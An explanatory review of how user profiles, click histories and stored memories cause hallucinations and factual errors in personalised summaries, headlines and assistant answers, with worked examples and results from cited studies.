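# Hallucination and Factual Inconsistency When Text Generation Is Conditioned on User Information

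## What a personalised text has to be faithful to

Conditional text generation means producing text from a given input, such as minutes from a meeting transcript, a headline from a news article or an answer from a question. Large language models, the systems behind assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, now do much of this work. Many products also give the model information about the user who will read the result, such as clicked headlines, a personal description, facts from earlier conversations or a stated preference for short answers. Personalisation means using this information to adapt the output to a particular user.

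User information is meant to change the text, which makes errors in the text hard to recognise. Two readers may receive different summaries of the same article because they care about different parts of it, or because one summary is wrong. Telling these cases apart requires a rule for what each statement should be checked against. For statements about an event, the natural standard is the source document, such as the article, transcript or record that the text should report. But a personalised text often also makes statements about its reader, which a news article cannot support.

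### Adding the reader to the input

A language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step it assigns a probability to every possible next token. The probability of a whole output is the product of the probabilities assigned to its tokens, so a model with a given input defines a probability distribution over all the texts it might write. In *When Personalization Misleads*, Sun, Zhan and colleagues (2026) write this distribution as p(y | x), where x is the question and y is the response. With user information u in the input, it becomes p(y | x, u). For a summary, x is the source document and the request to summarise it.

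A user's preference about the manner of an answer can change the answer itself. *Benchmarking and Improving LLM Robustness for Personalized Generation* (Okite, Deng and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which a model had to choose how many times a cat can die. Given the question alone, the model correctly chose once. When the preference "I prefer answers that provide context and background information" was added, it chose "A cat has nine lives" and illustrated the saying with a cat that survives a fall, a fight and a near miss with a car.

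Sun and colleagues define a personalisation-induced hallucination as exactly this kind of flip. If y* is the correct answer, it occurs when

- the most probable y under p(y | x) is y*, and
- the most probable y under p(y | x, u) is something else.

The definition works for questions with one correct answer. A news article has many acceptable summaries, so there is no single y* to compare with, and a summary can have an error in one clause and be correct elsewhere. The definition also excludes errors that the model makes both with and without u, even though they also mislead the reader.

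### Four routes for user information

*Personalization of Large Language Models* (Zhang, Rossi and colleagues, 2024) lists several kinds of user information: fixed attributes such as age and occupation, interaction histories, text the user has written, and the user's choices between pairs of outputs. This information reaches the model by four main routes.

A learned user vector is a list of numbers that represents the user's interests. Yang, Lian and Ao (2025) built a headline generator around one in *Fact-Preserved Personalized News Headline Generation*. The generator turns each headline in the click history into a vector and averages these vectors, giving more weight to clicks that resemble the new article. The average replaces the marker that normally opens the output, so every word of the headline depends on it. Inspecting the vector does not reveal which past click is influencing the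 wording. Yang and colleagues warn that the vector may introduce misinformation during generation when none of the clicks relates to the article.

A user profile in the prompt is written in ordinary language. The user may write it, or another language model may compile it. *A Survey of Personalized Large Language Models* (2025) describes systems that condense past dialogues or browsing histories into a short text and store it. In *Evaluating the Hidden Costs of Personalization in Large Language Models*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested models with profiles of ten attributes, including age, profession, physical and mental health, and preferences. They included the whole profile with every question, even arithmetic questions.

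Memories are facts from earlier conversations that an assistant stores and later puts back into the model's input. The system usually retrieves only a few. It converts the question and each memory into vectors q and h, computes their cosine similarity, (q · h) / (‖q‖ ‖h‖), and selects the k memories with the highest values; Wang and colleagues mainly used three. This similarity reflects shared subject matter, which is a poor guide to usefulness. *How Does Personalized Memory Shape LLM Behavior?* (Feng, Gan and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who asks for audio to help with sleep. The system retrieves the user's liking for music with a strong rhythm, and the model may then recommend fast tracks. Selecting the top k also returns memories when none are relevant. *OP-Bench* (Hu, Long and colleagues, 2026) found that memory systems returned a substantial number of entries for questions unrelated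 to anything the user had talked about.

Stated preferences describe the answer a user wants, and the system attaches them to the request. Okite and colleagues tested preferences such as cultural context, practical examples and fewer technical terms. These preferences may reveal nothing else about the user.

How user information reaches the model affects how often it makes superfluous personal references, but the evidence does not yield a simple ranking of methods. On a scale where 100 means no such references, Wang and colleagues scored Claude Haiku 4.5 at 12.0 with a profile in the prompt and 99.6 with fetched memories alone. On a similar test with questions unrelated to the memories, Hu and colleagues saw GPT-4o-mini fall from 99.9 without memories to 77.6 with plain similarity search and 38.0 with a more elaborate memory system. One difference that may explain the gap between the two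 studies' memory results is that Wang and colleagues used a router that could skip the search for questions it classified as needing no memories.

According to Sun and colleagues, commercial assistants mostly put user information into the prompt because this is cheap and scales well. Findings about learned vectors in headline generators therefore need to be retested before anyone applies them to a chat assistant.

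### Faithful and factual

A text is faithful if the source document supports every claim in it. It is factual if every claim is true of the world, whatever the source document contains. Suppose an article reports that a town council voted 7 to 4 to close the Marsh Lane swimming pool because of repair costs, and that the pool opened in 1962. In fact, the pool opened in 1958, and the town has a second pool that the article doesn't mention.

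| Sentence in the summary | Faithful? | Factual? |
|---|---|---|
| The council voted 7 to 4 to close the pool. | Yes | Yes |
| The pool opened in 1962. | Yes | No |
| The town has a second pool. | No | Yes |
| The council closed the pool because few people used it. | No | No |

Only the last sentence is a hallucination in the narrow sense of a fluent claim that neither the source document nor the facts support. Many researchers use the word for anything the source does not support, so they would also include the second pool.

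The standard that matters depends on the task. Minutes and headlines have to be faithful to their sources. General-knowledge questions, like the cat question, often come without a source document, so a tester can check only whether the answer is true. Results from headline generation and question answering therefore measure different things, even where both are called factuality.

### Contradicting the source and adding to it

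*On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization* (Maynez, Narayan and colleagues, 2020) distinguishes two kinds of hallucination by where their material comes from. Intrinsic hallucinations misrepresent material from the source document, while extrinsic ones add material that the document does not contain. The paper's main example is a BBC article about Zac Goldsmith, who had won the Conservative nomination for mayor of London, with Labour's Sadiq Khan as his likely rival. One system's summary called Khan a "former London mayor", which is an intrinsic error. Another called the candidate Nigel Goldsmith, which is an extrinsic error. Intrinsic errors typically contradict the source, but the definition also covers combinations of names and roles that the article does not confirm.

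Maynez and colleagues asked trained annotators to check one-sentence summaries of 500 BBC articles for hallucinations. For each of the four systems, between 73% and 79% of summaries contained a hallucination in the wide sense. Extrinsic hallucinations were much more common than intrinsic ones, and over 90% of them were wrong. Those systems are obsolete, and the rates do not describe current models. A more durable finding is that 77% of the journalists' own summaries also contained material that the articles did not support, because the journalists had added background they knew. Maynez and colleagues presumed this background to be true and argued that such additions are acceptable where they improve a summary, while noting that the field had reached no consensus. The *Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation* (2022) also says that true additions could improve summaries.

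In *Summarization is Not Dead Yet*, Liu, Whitehouse and colleagues (2026) compared human summaries with those of five models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. When they checked claims against the source alone, the human summaries scored below the models' average on one of five datasets, the one whose instructions invite accessible explanations of technical terms. The human summaries recovered when the check drew on outside knowledge. Liu and colleagues attribute this to people more often adding context on purpose and models more often fabricating it. A user profile might require explaining a term to a lay reader, so a source-only check will count some successful personalisation as error.

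User information also blurs the distinction between intrinsic and extrinsic errors, because the input now includes both the source and the user's profile. A summary that moves an event to the reader's home town adds to the source, but the model took the town from the profile. Intrinsic errors can come from user information too. Yang and colleagues reproduce a headline that names the wrong golfer, though both golfers' names were in the article. The labels describe how a text departs from its source, so to find out whether u caused the departure, a tester has to compare the output with what the same model writes from x alone.

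### What the reader may change

Zhang and colleagues picture the goal as a set within a set: the outputs that suit a particular user are a small part of the high-quality outputs for x. Personalisation would then choose among good texts and never leave them. But they define high quality as a probability above some threshold, p(y | x) ≥ δ, and Maynez and colleagues point out that a text inconsistent with its input can still have a reasonable probability. Support makes a safer boundary. Let F(x) be the outputs in which the source backs every claim about the event. User information may shift probability from one member of F(x) to another, and should not shift it outside. (A product that welcomes true background can widen the set to include it, provided that something other than the profile vouches for the addition.)

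So u can change the selection, order, wording and level of detail. A taxpayer's summary of the pool article might open with the repair costs, a swimmer's might open with the closure, and a newcomer's might use plainer words. All three must keep the council as the body that voted, 7 to 4 as the result, and repair costs as the reason. Who did what, the numbers, the causes and the degree of certainty must match the source. Certainty is perhaps the easiest of these to lose, since for a reader who likes brevity the system may shorten "the council expects the repairs to cost £2 million" to "the repairs cost £2 million".

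Existing systems use this freedom. *Comparative Personalization for Multi-document Summarization* (2025) describes a summariser that compares documents the user wrote with documents by other people to find a writing style and focus to follow. *Re-FRAME the Meeting Summarization SCOPE* (2025) describes a meeting summariser that selects facts for a reader profile and fits the language to the reader's expertise. With the personalising step, its hallucination score improved from 3 to 2 and its omission score from 2 to 1. These one-point changes on a coarse scale are some evidence, though weak, that personalisation need not reduce accuracy.

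Selection needs the most careful checking, because a summary can mislead by omission even when every sentence is faithful. For example, a summary for an opponent of the closure could accurately report the four votes against it and leave out the seven in favour. Min, Lee and colleagues (2025) score faithfulness separately from completeness, the share of a document's key facts that a summary covers, in *Towards Multi-dimensional Evaluation of LLM Summarization across Domains and Languages*. On English documents, Gemma 2 27B ranked third of eight models for faithfulness, at 87%, but sixth for completeness, at 37%.

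### Claims about the event and claims about the reader

For the sentence "As a season-ticket holder, you will lose your regular pool when Marsh Lane closes" to be faithful, the article has to support the closure and the profile has to support the season ticket. The loss follows only from both together, and only if the ticket is for that pool. Zhang and colleagues similarly list factual correctness and accurate representation of user data as separate requirements.

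Evidence about the user cannot replace evidence about the subject of the text, or vice versa. A stored memory of the user saying that the council was unanimous is good evidence of what the user believes, but not of how the council voted. Similarly, an article about swimmers is not evidence that its reader swims. A claim check, which splits an output into single statements and tests each against a specified body of evidence, must therefore first match each statement with the right evidence.

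A profile can also be wrong about the person. Many systems infer profiles from behaviour, and past interactions may not reflect what someone wants now. A text that is faithful to the profile can then be wrong about the reader, just as a summary can faithfully repeat the wrong opening date for the pool from its source.

User information can spoil a text in six main ways:

- Swapping an entity: a person or thing from the user's history replaces the one in the source.
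- Importing a profile fact where it has no bearing. Wang and colleagues found that adding a profile cut accuracy on arithmetic, common-sense and general-knowledge questions by up to 4.3%.
- Misleading selection. In the same tests, GPT-5.4's advice covered 87.4% of the options useful to a given user without a profile, and 34.2% with one.
- Agreeing with a false belief. Hu and colleagues scored GPT-4o-mini's resistance to users' factual mistakes at 81.0 out of 100 without memories and 38.6 with plain similarity search.
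- Inventing facts about the user, for instance by confirming a past event that the memory store does not contain. GPT-4o-mini's resistance fell from 68.5 to 26.8 here, but Gemini 2.5 Flash managed only 26.4 with no memories at all, so user information is not the sole cause.
- Cutting reasoning short, when a preference for brevity removes steps that a hard question needs. Okite and colleagues report this for questions that require complex reasoning; on short factual questions, preferences for clarity and concision did the least harm.

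## How click histories put the wrong facts into news headlines

Swapped entities are easiest to see in personalised news headlines. A headline usually makes a single claim, and the user information is a list of other headlines, so a reader can often trace a wrong name to its source. Most models in this research are small and trained only to generate these headlines.

### The PENS dataset and its models

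*PENS* (Ao, Wang and colleagues, 2021) presented the dataset that later headline studies use. The dataset comes from four weeks of Microsoft News logs in June and July 2019 and contains 113,762 English articles and 500,000 records of homepage visits by 445,765 users. Each record lists the articles the site displayed, the ones the user clicked, and the user's earlier clicks.

The logs contain no personalised headlines, because each article had one headline for everybody. To collect personalised headlines for testing, Ao and colleagues recruited 103 college students who were native English speakers. Each student browsed 1,000 headlines and marked at least 50 as interesting, which served as a click history. Each then read 200 other articles with the titles hidden and wrote the headlines they would have preferred. Professional editors removed headlines that were factually wrong or did not match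 the article.

The surviving headlines show that people can personalise without inventing anything. For an article about Venezuelans hurrying into Peru ahead of new entry rules, one annotator put the new rules first, and another wrote about the danger and discrimination migrants face.

A PENS model has two parts. The user encoder turns the clicked headlines into one vector, u. Ao and colleagues trained it to predict clicks, so that the dot product of u with an article's vector is high when the user is likely to click on that article. They then froze the encoder. The headline generator reads the article with a transformer, the type of neural network behind today's language models, and writes with a pointer network, which can either choose a word from its vocabulary or copy one from the article. At step t, the probability of word w is

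P(w) = p_gen · P_vocab(w) + (1 − p_gen) · Σ a(t, j),

where the sum runs over every position j at which w occurs in the article. The attention weights a(t, j) set how strongly the generator draws on each position, and p_gen sets the balance between choosing and copying.

Ao and colleagues tried three ways of injecting u: using it to set the decoder's starting state, feeding it into the attention weights, or feeding it into p_gen. They combined each method with six user encoders, making 18 variants. For most of the encoders, feeding u into the attention weights produced the headlines with the most word overlap with the annotators' headlines.

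Copying helps with rare names, which a small vocabulary may lack. But it only ensures that a copied name appears somewhere in the article, and the name can still have the wrong role in the headline.

### Justin Rose's record

Yang and colleagues reproduce a personalised headline that credited a golf record to the wrong player. The article said that Justin Rose had tied the record, but the user had clicked on stories about Tiger Woods, and the headline named Woods instead.

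Suppose that, without user information, the generator would begin the headline with "Rose" with probability 0.6 and "Woods" with probability 0.2, which makes the odds three to one for Rose. If adding the user information u multiplies the odds of Woods against Rose by five, they become five to three for Woods. The generator can then complete the headline as before, producing one that is fluent and on topic but factually wrong.

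Two features of these systems make such a shift likely. The first is the lack of personalised headlines to learn from. Training instead treats the headline of each article a user clicked as if it were written for that user. But an editor wrote each headline for all readers, so it doesn't show how to adapt an article to one of them. People who click on Woods stories tend to click on more of them, so in the training examples a history full of Woods often accompanies a headline about Woods. Because training strengthens any cue that helps predict the next word, the generator can learn to favour the word "Woods" for such a user partly regardless of the article. This does no harm when the article is about Woods, but it fails when Rose is the subject and Woods a secondary figure.

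The stand-ins can enter training directly or through a reward. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Improved Personalized Headline Generation via Denoising Fake Interests from Implicit Feedback*, use the direct route in an early stage of training: their generator receives the user vector and the article, and learns to reproduce the original headline. Ao and colleagues instead gave the generator one random vector, the same for all users, while it learned from original headlines. They brought in real user vectors afterwards, with reinforcement learning, which adjusts a model towards outputs that earn a high reward. Their reward was the average of three scores:

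- the dot product of u with the vector of the generated headline
- fluency, as estimated by a separate language model
- word overlap with the best-matching sentences of the article, as a measure of factual consistency and coverage.

Because the user encoder had learned from clicks, the dot product in effect estimates how likely this user is to click the headline. A headline about Woods should score well for a Woods fan. The overlap score penalizes a wrong name only slightly. If the article contains the sentence "Rose tied the course record", the headline "Woods tied the course record" shares four of its five words and three of its four word pairs with that sentence, and still scores about 0.78 out of 1. A better match with the user vector can make up for that loss.

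The other feature is that nothing in the design sets the user vector's influence to zero when the click history is irrelevant to the article. In the PENS models, the user vector u depends only on the click history and stays the same for every article. When u feeds into the attention weights, it affects them at every word of the headline. If nothing in the history bears on the article, the generator still receives the same kind of vector. The weighted average in Yang and colleagues' own generator does not help when every click is irrelevant.

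The user's clicks in the Rose example were about golf, so the history was relevant, and a filter that admitted only clicks on the same subject would have let the Woods stories through. Liu and colleagues' headline study has a clearer example of an irrelevant history. The user had clicked on a story about a wooden sculpture of Melania Trump. For an article originally titled "Here's when social security benefits could be cut", a later pointer-network model called PNG wrote "Possible impact of Melania Trump's social security reductions". Donald Trump had proposed the cuts, so the shared surname may have led the model to name Melania. In another example, a user who had clicked on a story about the basketball player Stephen Curry received a headline in which Curry responds to the commentator Stephen A. Smith. The article was about Kevin Durant, but Curry and Smith share a first name.

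Liu and colleagues blame accidental clicks, after which the user left the article within seconds. An accidental click may explain why Melania Trump was in the profile, but even a deliberate click on the sculpture story would have been no better evidence about social security.

### How much of the low score comes from personalisation

A few striking headlines cannot show how common the problem is. Yang and colleagues scored several generators with FactCC, a model trained to classify whether a text is consistent with its source. Four PENS models scored between 50 and 53 out of 100, while BART, a general text generator that received no user information, scored 86.67. Personalisation appears at first sight to lower the score by about 35 points.

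But BART also had a large advantage unrelated to users. It was pretrained, meaning it had learned from a large body of general text before being trained to write headlines. The PENS models started with ready-made vectors for single words and learned the rest from the news data. Yang and colleagues also tested generators that had neither pretraining nor user information, and these scored between 53 and 65, which is 22 to 34 points below BART.

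The last case to compare is a pretrained model given user information. *Panoramic Interests* (Lian, Ao and colleagues, 2025) describes SCAPE, a personalised generator built on the small pretrained model FlanT5-base, and reports the same kind of consistency score.

| Generator | Pretrained? | User information? | Consistency score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four PENS models (Yang and colleagues) | No | Yes | 50–53 |
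| Generators without user data (Yang and colleagues) | No | No | 53–65 |
| BART (Yang and colleagues) | Yes | No | 86.67 |
| SCAPE (Lian and colleagues) | Yes | Yes | 92.36 |

Pretrained models score more than 20 points higher than models without pretraining, whether or not they have user information. Among models without pretraining, those with user information score somewhat lower than those without it, while among pretrained models they score higher. The last two rows show that a personalised generator can score above the 50s, but not that click histories improve accuracy, because SCAPE and BART differ in many other ways. SCAPE is a hard test of this because it adds the user vector to the input for every token of the headline. In Lian and colleagues' comparison, GPT-4o scored 90.11 from a prompt and PNG scored 51.23. Yang and colleagues' own model, which has both pretraining and training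 aimed at consistency, scored 89.55.

Estimating how much personalisation lowers the PENS models' scores requires a generator that matches them in everything but the user vector. Ao and colleagues describe their base generator as a transformer encoder with a pointer-network decoder. PG+Transformer is the one model tested by Yang and colleagues that has this design and uses no user data. It scored only slightly higher than the PENS models, so personalisation can account for a few of the 35 points, and the missing pretraining is the most likely source of most of the rest. Even between the best generator without user data, regardless of architecture, and the worst PENS model, the difference is only about 15 points.

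The difference of a few points is not a clean estimate of the effect of personalisation either. The PENS models went through a reinforcement stage that rewarded fluency and word overlap, which could have raised or lowered their consistency whatever effect the user vector had. Ao and colleagues' training procedure already included a generator with one random vector for all users, which could have provided a closer comparison. If they had put it through the same reinforcement stage without the user-match reward, any remaining difference would have come from personalisation. Their results don't include such a model, and instead compare the 18 variants with two older generators, Pointer-Gen and PG+RL-ROUGE.

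Ao and colleagues found that personalisation improves headlines, but their comparison doesn't isolate its effect. Their best variant scored 28.01 on single-word overlap with the annotators' headlines, against 19.86 for Pointer-Gen. The two models differ in encoder and training as well as in user information. When discussing why Pointer-Gen omitted important details, Ao and colleagues themselves credit the reward for coverage.

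The Rose headline is still a problem. A generator that scores in the 50s without user information has fewer correct headlines for that information to spoil, so the average may understate what the same user vector would do to a better generator. FactCC also doesn't separate kinds of inconsistency. A headline that gets a figure wrong lowers the score as much as one that adds a name from the click history, and some of the PENS models' failures must be ordinary mistakes of weak generators. The average could also stay level if user information corrected some headlines and introduced errors into others.

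Human readers gave a similar ranking in a very small study. Liu and colleagues asked five graduate students to rank headlines from four models for 20 articles each, from 1 (best) to 4 (worst). PNG came last on consistency with the article, with an average rank of 3.68. GTP, a personalised model with a pretrained base, averaged 1.68, compared with 3.02 for T5-small, which had no user information. But PNG averaged 2.11 on fluency, almost level with the best model's 2.10, so its errors did not come with clumsy writing that might have warned a reader.

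### A personalisation score that rewards the error

Researchers also want to know whether a headline suits its reader, but the usual evidence for this is weak. Yang and colleagues measured personalisation by how similar a generated headline was to the titles the user had clicked before. This is reasonable up to a point, because a headline for a golf fan should have something in common with what golf fans read.

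This calculation does not use the article. Suppose the user once clicked on "Tiger Woods chases another record". The accurate headline "Justin Rose ties record" shares one word with that title, and the false headline "Tiger Woods ties record" shares three, so the false one counts as better personalised. A similarity measure based on vectors would probably score the false headline higher too, because names carry much of a short title's meaning. A system could even get a perfect score by ignoring the article and printing a title the user has already clicked on.

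This also makes a trade-off between the two scores hard to interpret. If a change to a model raises consistency and lowers click similarity, the model may have become less personalized, or it may just have stopped inserting names from the history. The same weakness is more damaging in the PENS reward, where a match with past clicks helps train the generator.

In *PerSEval*, Dasgupta, Chander and colleagues (2024) prove a related result, that a model can score well on another measure, EGISES, without giving readers the summaries they want. EGISES measures whether a model's summaries of one document for different readers differ in proportion to how much those readers' ideal summaries differ. In their example, one reader of an article about the war between Israel and Hamas is interested in civilian suffering and another in the fighting. A model could score well by writing about the Israeli prime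 minister for one and about protests for the other, because these summaries differ about as much as the ones the readers wanted.

The geometric proof represents the document, the summaries users want and the generated summaries as points, with distance standing for difference in content. Rotating all the generated summaries together around the document keeps their distances from each other and from the document the same. The EGISES score therefore stays the same, even though the generated summaries can end up further from the ones users want. Dasgupta and colleagues conclude that EGISES measures responsiveness, which is necessary but not sufficient for personalisation. Their replacement, PerSEval, multiplies the EGISES score by a penalty factor that falls from 1 towards 0 as accuracy drops. In tests of ten summarisation models on PENS data, PerSEval had a correlation of 0.73 with human judgements.

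Such a penalty would remove the reward for printing an old title, but it would do less to prevent a swapped name. PerSEval measures accuracy by how close a summary is to the one the reader would have written, and a headline that names Woods instead of Rose can match that summary in every other word. Lian and colleagues note that the field has no widely accepted measure of personalisation. They had a language model compare each generated headline with the original, taking the user's clicks into account. They reported factual consistency separately, so at least a good match with the clicks does not hide a false headline.

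## Why irrelevant context misleads large language models

Large language models make mistakes similar to those of headline generators, even though chat assistants are not trained on their users' clicks and so cannot learn to link click histories with names. Experiments point to three causes. Words in the prompt become more likely to appear in the output. Irrelevant sentences can disrupt reasoning, even when none of their words appear in the answer. A prompt can also contain a claim that conflicts with the source document or with what the model learned in training.

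### Words already in the prompt

Niu, Yuan and colleagues (2025) named the first effect contextual entrainment in *Llama See, Llama Do*. They put a short text before a factual question and measured how it changed the model's scores for the next token. For a question about the colour of the inside of a mango, the text was a true fact of the same kind (bananas are white inside), an unrelated true fact (the capital of Canada is Ottawa) or a random word (such as "Promotion").

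In all five models, GPT-2 XL and four versions of Meta's Llama, a word became more likely as an answer when it appeared in the added text. Such words typically started with probabilities between 0.00001 and 0.001, and the added text could make them 10 to 100 times more likely. Even random words gained, so the effect doesn't depend on relevance. Its size does depend on meaning, since false statements about bananas or other countries raised the probability of their words more than true statements did.

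Niu and colleagues report most of their results in logits, the raw scores that a model converts into probabilities. The difference between two tokens' logits is the natural logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities. When Llama-3.1-8B had to name a country's capital, the correct city led the distracting one by 10.76 logits. Adding a true sentence about another country's capital cut the lead to 7.69. The distracting city rose from an average rank of about 1,757 among all tokens to 37.5, but the correct capital still ranked first. The lead was much smaller on other questions. For the inside colour of fruits, the correct answer led by only 0.97 logits with the added sentence.

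Niu and colleagues traced the effect to particular attention heads, the parts of a transformer that carry information from earlier tokens to the current position. They trained an on-off switch for each of the 1,024 heads in Llama-3.1-8B to find a small set whose removal would stop the effect. For capital cities they found 36 heads, and switching these off raised the correct capital's lead to 13.20 logits and returned the distracting city to an average rank of about 1,290. They found different sets, of 30 to 110 heads, for other kinds of fact, and concluded that the heads are specific to the kind of fact.

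Zheng and Shi (2026) later qualified this conclusion in *From Relation-Specific Heads to Shared Interventions*. They searched the same model for heads using 19 kinds of word relation. A single set of 80 heads, found using a mixture of these relations, countered the distraction about as well as separate sets found for each relation. At least some of the copying therefore uses components shared across relations.

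The boost also changes what models write. Liu and Chu (2026), in *Sentence-Level Contextual Entrainment in Large Language Models*, asked models questions such as which country Tokyo is in, with and without a preceding sentence such as "Paris is part of France." Three instruction-tuned models, which are trained further to follow requests as chat assistants do, answered about 80% correctly without the sentence and 76% with it. Accuracy fell to 63% when the sentence made a false claim about the subject of the question ("Tokyo is part of France"). The same models lost much more accuracy before instruction tuning, so results from untuned models probably overstate the danger for assistants.

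Larger models do not clearly avoid the effect. In *Better and Worse with Scale*, Kukreja, Sah and colleagues (2026) tested older, untuned models from 111 million to 13 billion parameters. As size increased, the boost from a false statement about the question's subject fell from 9.69 to 2.30 logits, while the boost from a random word rose from 0.82 to 1.97. Most profile facts are true but irrelevant, and the boost from statements of that kind grew by roughly a quarter for each tenfold increase in size. Using whole sentences of opinion, Liu and Chu found a mild decrease with size in newer model families. Neither study covers the largest commercial models.

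### How a small boost changes a name

Suppose the article about the Marsh Lane pool says that Councillor Reed proposed the closure and Councillor Hale spoke against it. The user's profile mentions that they once wrote to Hale about parking. The model has written "The councillor who proposed the closure was" and must now generate a name.

Suppose also that the profile adds b to Hale's logit and leaves the other logits unchanged. We get the new probabilities by multiplying Hale's probability by eᵇ and then dividing every probability by the new total. If b is 0.5, eᵇ is about 1.65.

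| Case | Reed | Hale | Other words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow lead, no profile | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.10 |
| Narrow lead, boost of 0.5 | 0.40 | 0.52 | 0.08 |
| Wide lead, no profile | 0.97 | 0.01 | 0.02 |
| Wide lead, boost of 0.5 | 0.96 | 0.02 | 0.02 |

Hale becomes more likely than Reed when b exceeds the logarithm of the ratio of Reed's probability to Hale's. This threshold is 0.22 for the narrow lead and 4.57 for the wide one. A boost between these thresholds therefore puts the false name into the narrow-lead summary and leaves the wide-lead summary unchanged.

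Real boosts can be much larger than 0.5. Zheng and Shi found that one true but irrelevant fact cut the correct answer's lead by 3.86 logits on average. A boost of that size would raise Hale's probability from 0.01 to 0.32 in the wide case. Reed would still be the most probable name, but an assistant that picks words at random according to their probabilities, as many do, would write "Hale" about one time in three.

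That average is probably too high for a profile. It covers only the cases, about three-quarters of those tested, in which the added fact cut the lead by at least half a logit. The added facts also had the same form as the question, as in "The capital of Japan is Tokyo. The capital of China is". A note about a letter on parking doesn't set up a pattern like this for the summary to complete.

Whether a word is an error also depends on the words already written. Choosing "Hale" after "The councillor who proposed the closure was" is an error. If the model had instead begun the sentence with "Councillor", the same choice could have led to "Councillor Hale spoke against the closure", which is true and perhaps what this reader wants to know.

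### Irrelevant sentences and failed reasoning

Irrelevant context can also make a model fail problems it could otherwise solve. In *Large Language Models Can Be Easily Distracted by Irrelevant Context*, Shi, Chen and colleagues (2023) took 100 school mathematics problems that a model could already solve and added one sentence that did not affect the answer. They varied the sentence's topic, the people it named and the size of its numbers. OpenAI's code-davinci-002, working step by step, solved 95% of the original problems and 72.4% of a sample of the altered ones. It answered only 6 of the 100 problems correctly every time, across all the tested versions of the added sentence.

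In one problem, Maria pays $8 for a bar of soap that lasts two months, so a year's supply costs $48. The added sentence says that her neighbour buys shampoo every ten months. With one prompt style, the model used ten months as the interval for the soap and reached $960. With another, it repeated the shampoo sentence, ignored how long the soap lasts and answered $96. The second calculation did not use the number ten, so copying it from the added sentence cannot fully explain the mistake.

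Accuracy was 63.1% when the irrelevant sentence was on the problem's topic and 80.7% when it was off topic. Irrelevant sentences also lowered accuracy more when they mentioned someone connected to a character, such as a neighbour, than when they mentioned a stranger. This is a problem for assistants that retrieve memories by similarity of subject, because the irrelevant memories they retrieve will tend to be on topic. Telling the model that it could ignore irrelevant information raised accuracy only modestly, from 72.4% to 77.8%.

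The models in that study are obsolete, but irrelevant context has misled later ones too. *Lost in the Noise* (Lee, Jo and colleagues, 2026) added distracting material to 11 sets of tasks. Gemini 2.5 Pro averaged 77.8 without it, 70.8 with a random document, 62.5 with a random conversation and 48.0 with text written to look relevant to the task. The random conversation is the closest of these to an assistant's memories, although it did not come from the user. Its effect varied greatly by task. Scores fell only from 87.7 to 83.3 on competition mathematics, but from 74.8 to 40.0 on retail customer-service tasks, which require the model to use tools.

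Some models stay accurate despite a lot of irrelevant text. *The Logic Chain Breaking Point* (2026) reports tests on four-step deduction problems with irrelevant rules added. Gemma 3 27B and Mistral Small 3.2 still answered every problem correctly with 128 irrelevant rules, whereas a 14-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 dropped to 65% accuracy with 64 rules. Reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, were not reliably better than ordinary ones.

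The amount of added text explains little of this. In a control experiment in *QMFOL* (2026), another logic benchmark, adding 600 tokens of filler lowered Qwen3-32B's accuracy only from 76.74% to 75.69%. Competition between the added text and the material needed for the answer seems to matter more. *Extraneous Cognitive Load in Large Language Models* (Gupta, Liu and Zou, 2026) tested five open models on prompts containing several problems and a question about one of them. Making the other problems more similar to the target lowered accuracy in mathematics and especially in analogies, where each added problem suggested a competing rule. Greater similarity did not lower accuracy when the question named the people or things to follow.

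Accuracy on mathematics fell even more, from 89.5% to 55.1%, when Gupta and colleagues interleaved sentences from the different problems. A prompt that scatters profile facts through the source document might cause a similar drop, though they did not test profiles.

Tests with user information itself show smaller losses in accuracy. Wang and colleagues, for example, measured a fall of up to 4.3% when a profile was added. In individual answers, they saw models use the user's circumstances as part of an explanation, or turn a factual answer into personal advice. *PersonaCUABench* (2026) tested a current model, GPT-6 Astra, as an agent that operates a computer. Adding the user's profile lowered completion of information tasks by 0.027 on a scale from 0 to 1, and by 0.070 for older users. Answers for older users also became shorter, so some of the loss may come from omitted details rather than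 confusion.

User information can also change a model's reasoning on questions that have no correct answer. In *DRIFTLENS*, Fang, Xu and colleagues (2026) put facts such as age, occupation or disability before open-ended questions that did not depend on them. In Claude Sonnet 4.6 and three other models, these facts changed which values the written reasoning appealed to, such as personal feeling or preventing harm. Meaningless filler, made up of filler words, spaces and punctuation, had no significant effect on these values in the two models where the researchers ran that check in detail. This comparison shows that content matters, but not that facts about the user matter more than other facts.

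### When the inputs disagree

Neither of these causes requires a contradiction. In a knowledge conflict, two sources give different answers to the same question. The conflict may be between a passage in the prompt and what the model learned in training, or between two passages. (Researchers often call learned knowledge "parametric memory", which has nothing to do with the memories an assistant stores.)

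Models do not consistently favor either the passage in a prompt or their learned knowledge. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (2026) compares two earlier experiments. When researchers swapped a name in a passage, models kept to their learned answer 47% of the time. When others wrote fluent passages supporting a false answer, models followed the passage 96% of the time. The paper attributes the gap to the quality of the evidence. It also cites a drop in GPT-5.2's accuracy on questions that called for learned knowledge, from 89.2% to 33.7%, when the prompt contained a plausible passage that contradicted that knowledge.

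A model's learned knowledge can also interfere with its use of a passage. *Task Matters* (2025) reports that models did worse when they had to answer from a passage that contradicted what they had learned, except on tasks that required no knowledge, such as, presumably, copying text. A model may therefore summarise a surprising article incorrectly even without a user profile in the prompt. The search for a single internal mechanism has not settled how models choose between the prompt and learned knowledge. *Memory vs. Context?* (2026) cites evidence that attention heads favouring the prompt and those favouring learned knowledge can swap roles when the conflict changes slightly.

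Personalised summaries more often involve two passages, the source document and the user information. *MisleadQA* (Wang, Chu and colleagues, 2026) tested a similar situation. A question might ask for California's minimum wage on 1 January 2015. One passage gave the correct figure. A second gave the true figure for 2016, which does not answer the question. A third falsely gave the 2016 figure as the 2015 figure. Six open models with 8 to 32 billion parameters answered such questions in multiple-choice form. The rates below cover only questions they could answer without any passage.

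| Passages in the prompt | Chose the misleading answer |
|---|---|
| True but about something else | 29.3% |
| False | 75.4% |
| Correct, plus true but about something else | 0.9% |
| Correct, plus false | 21.0% |

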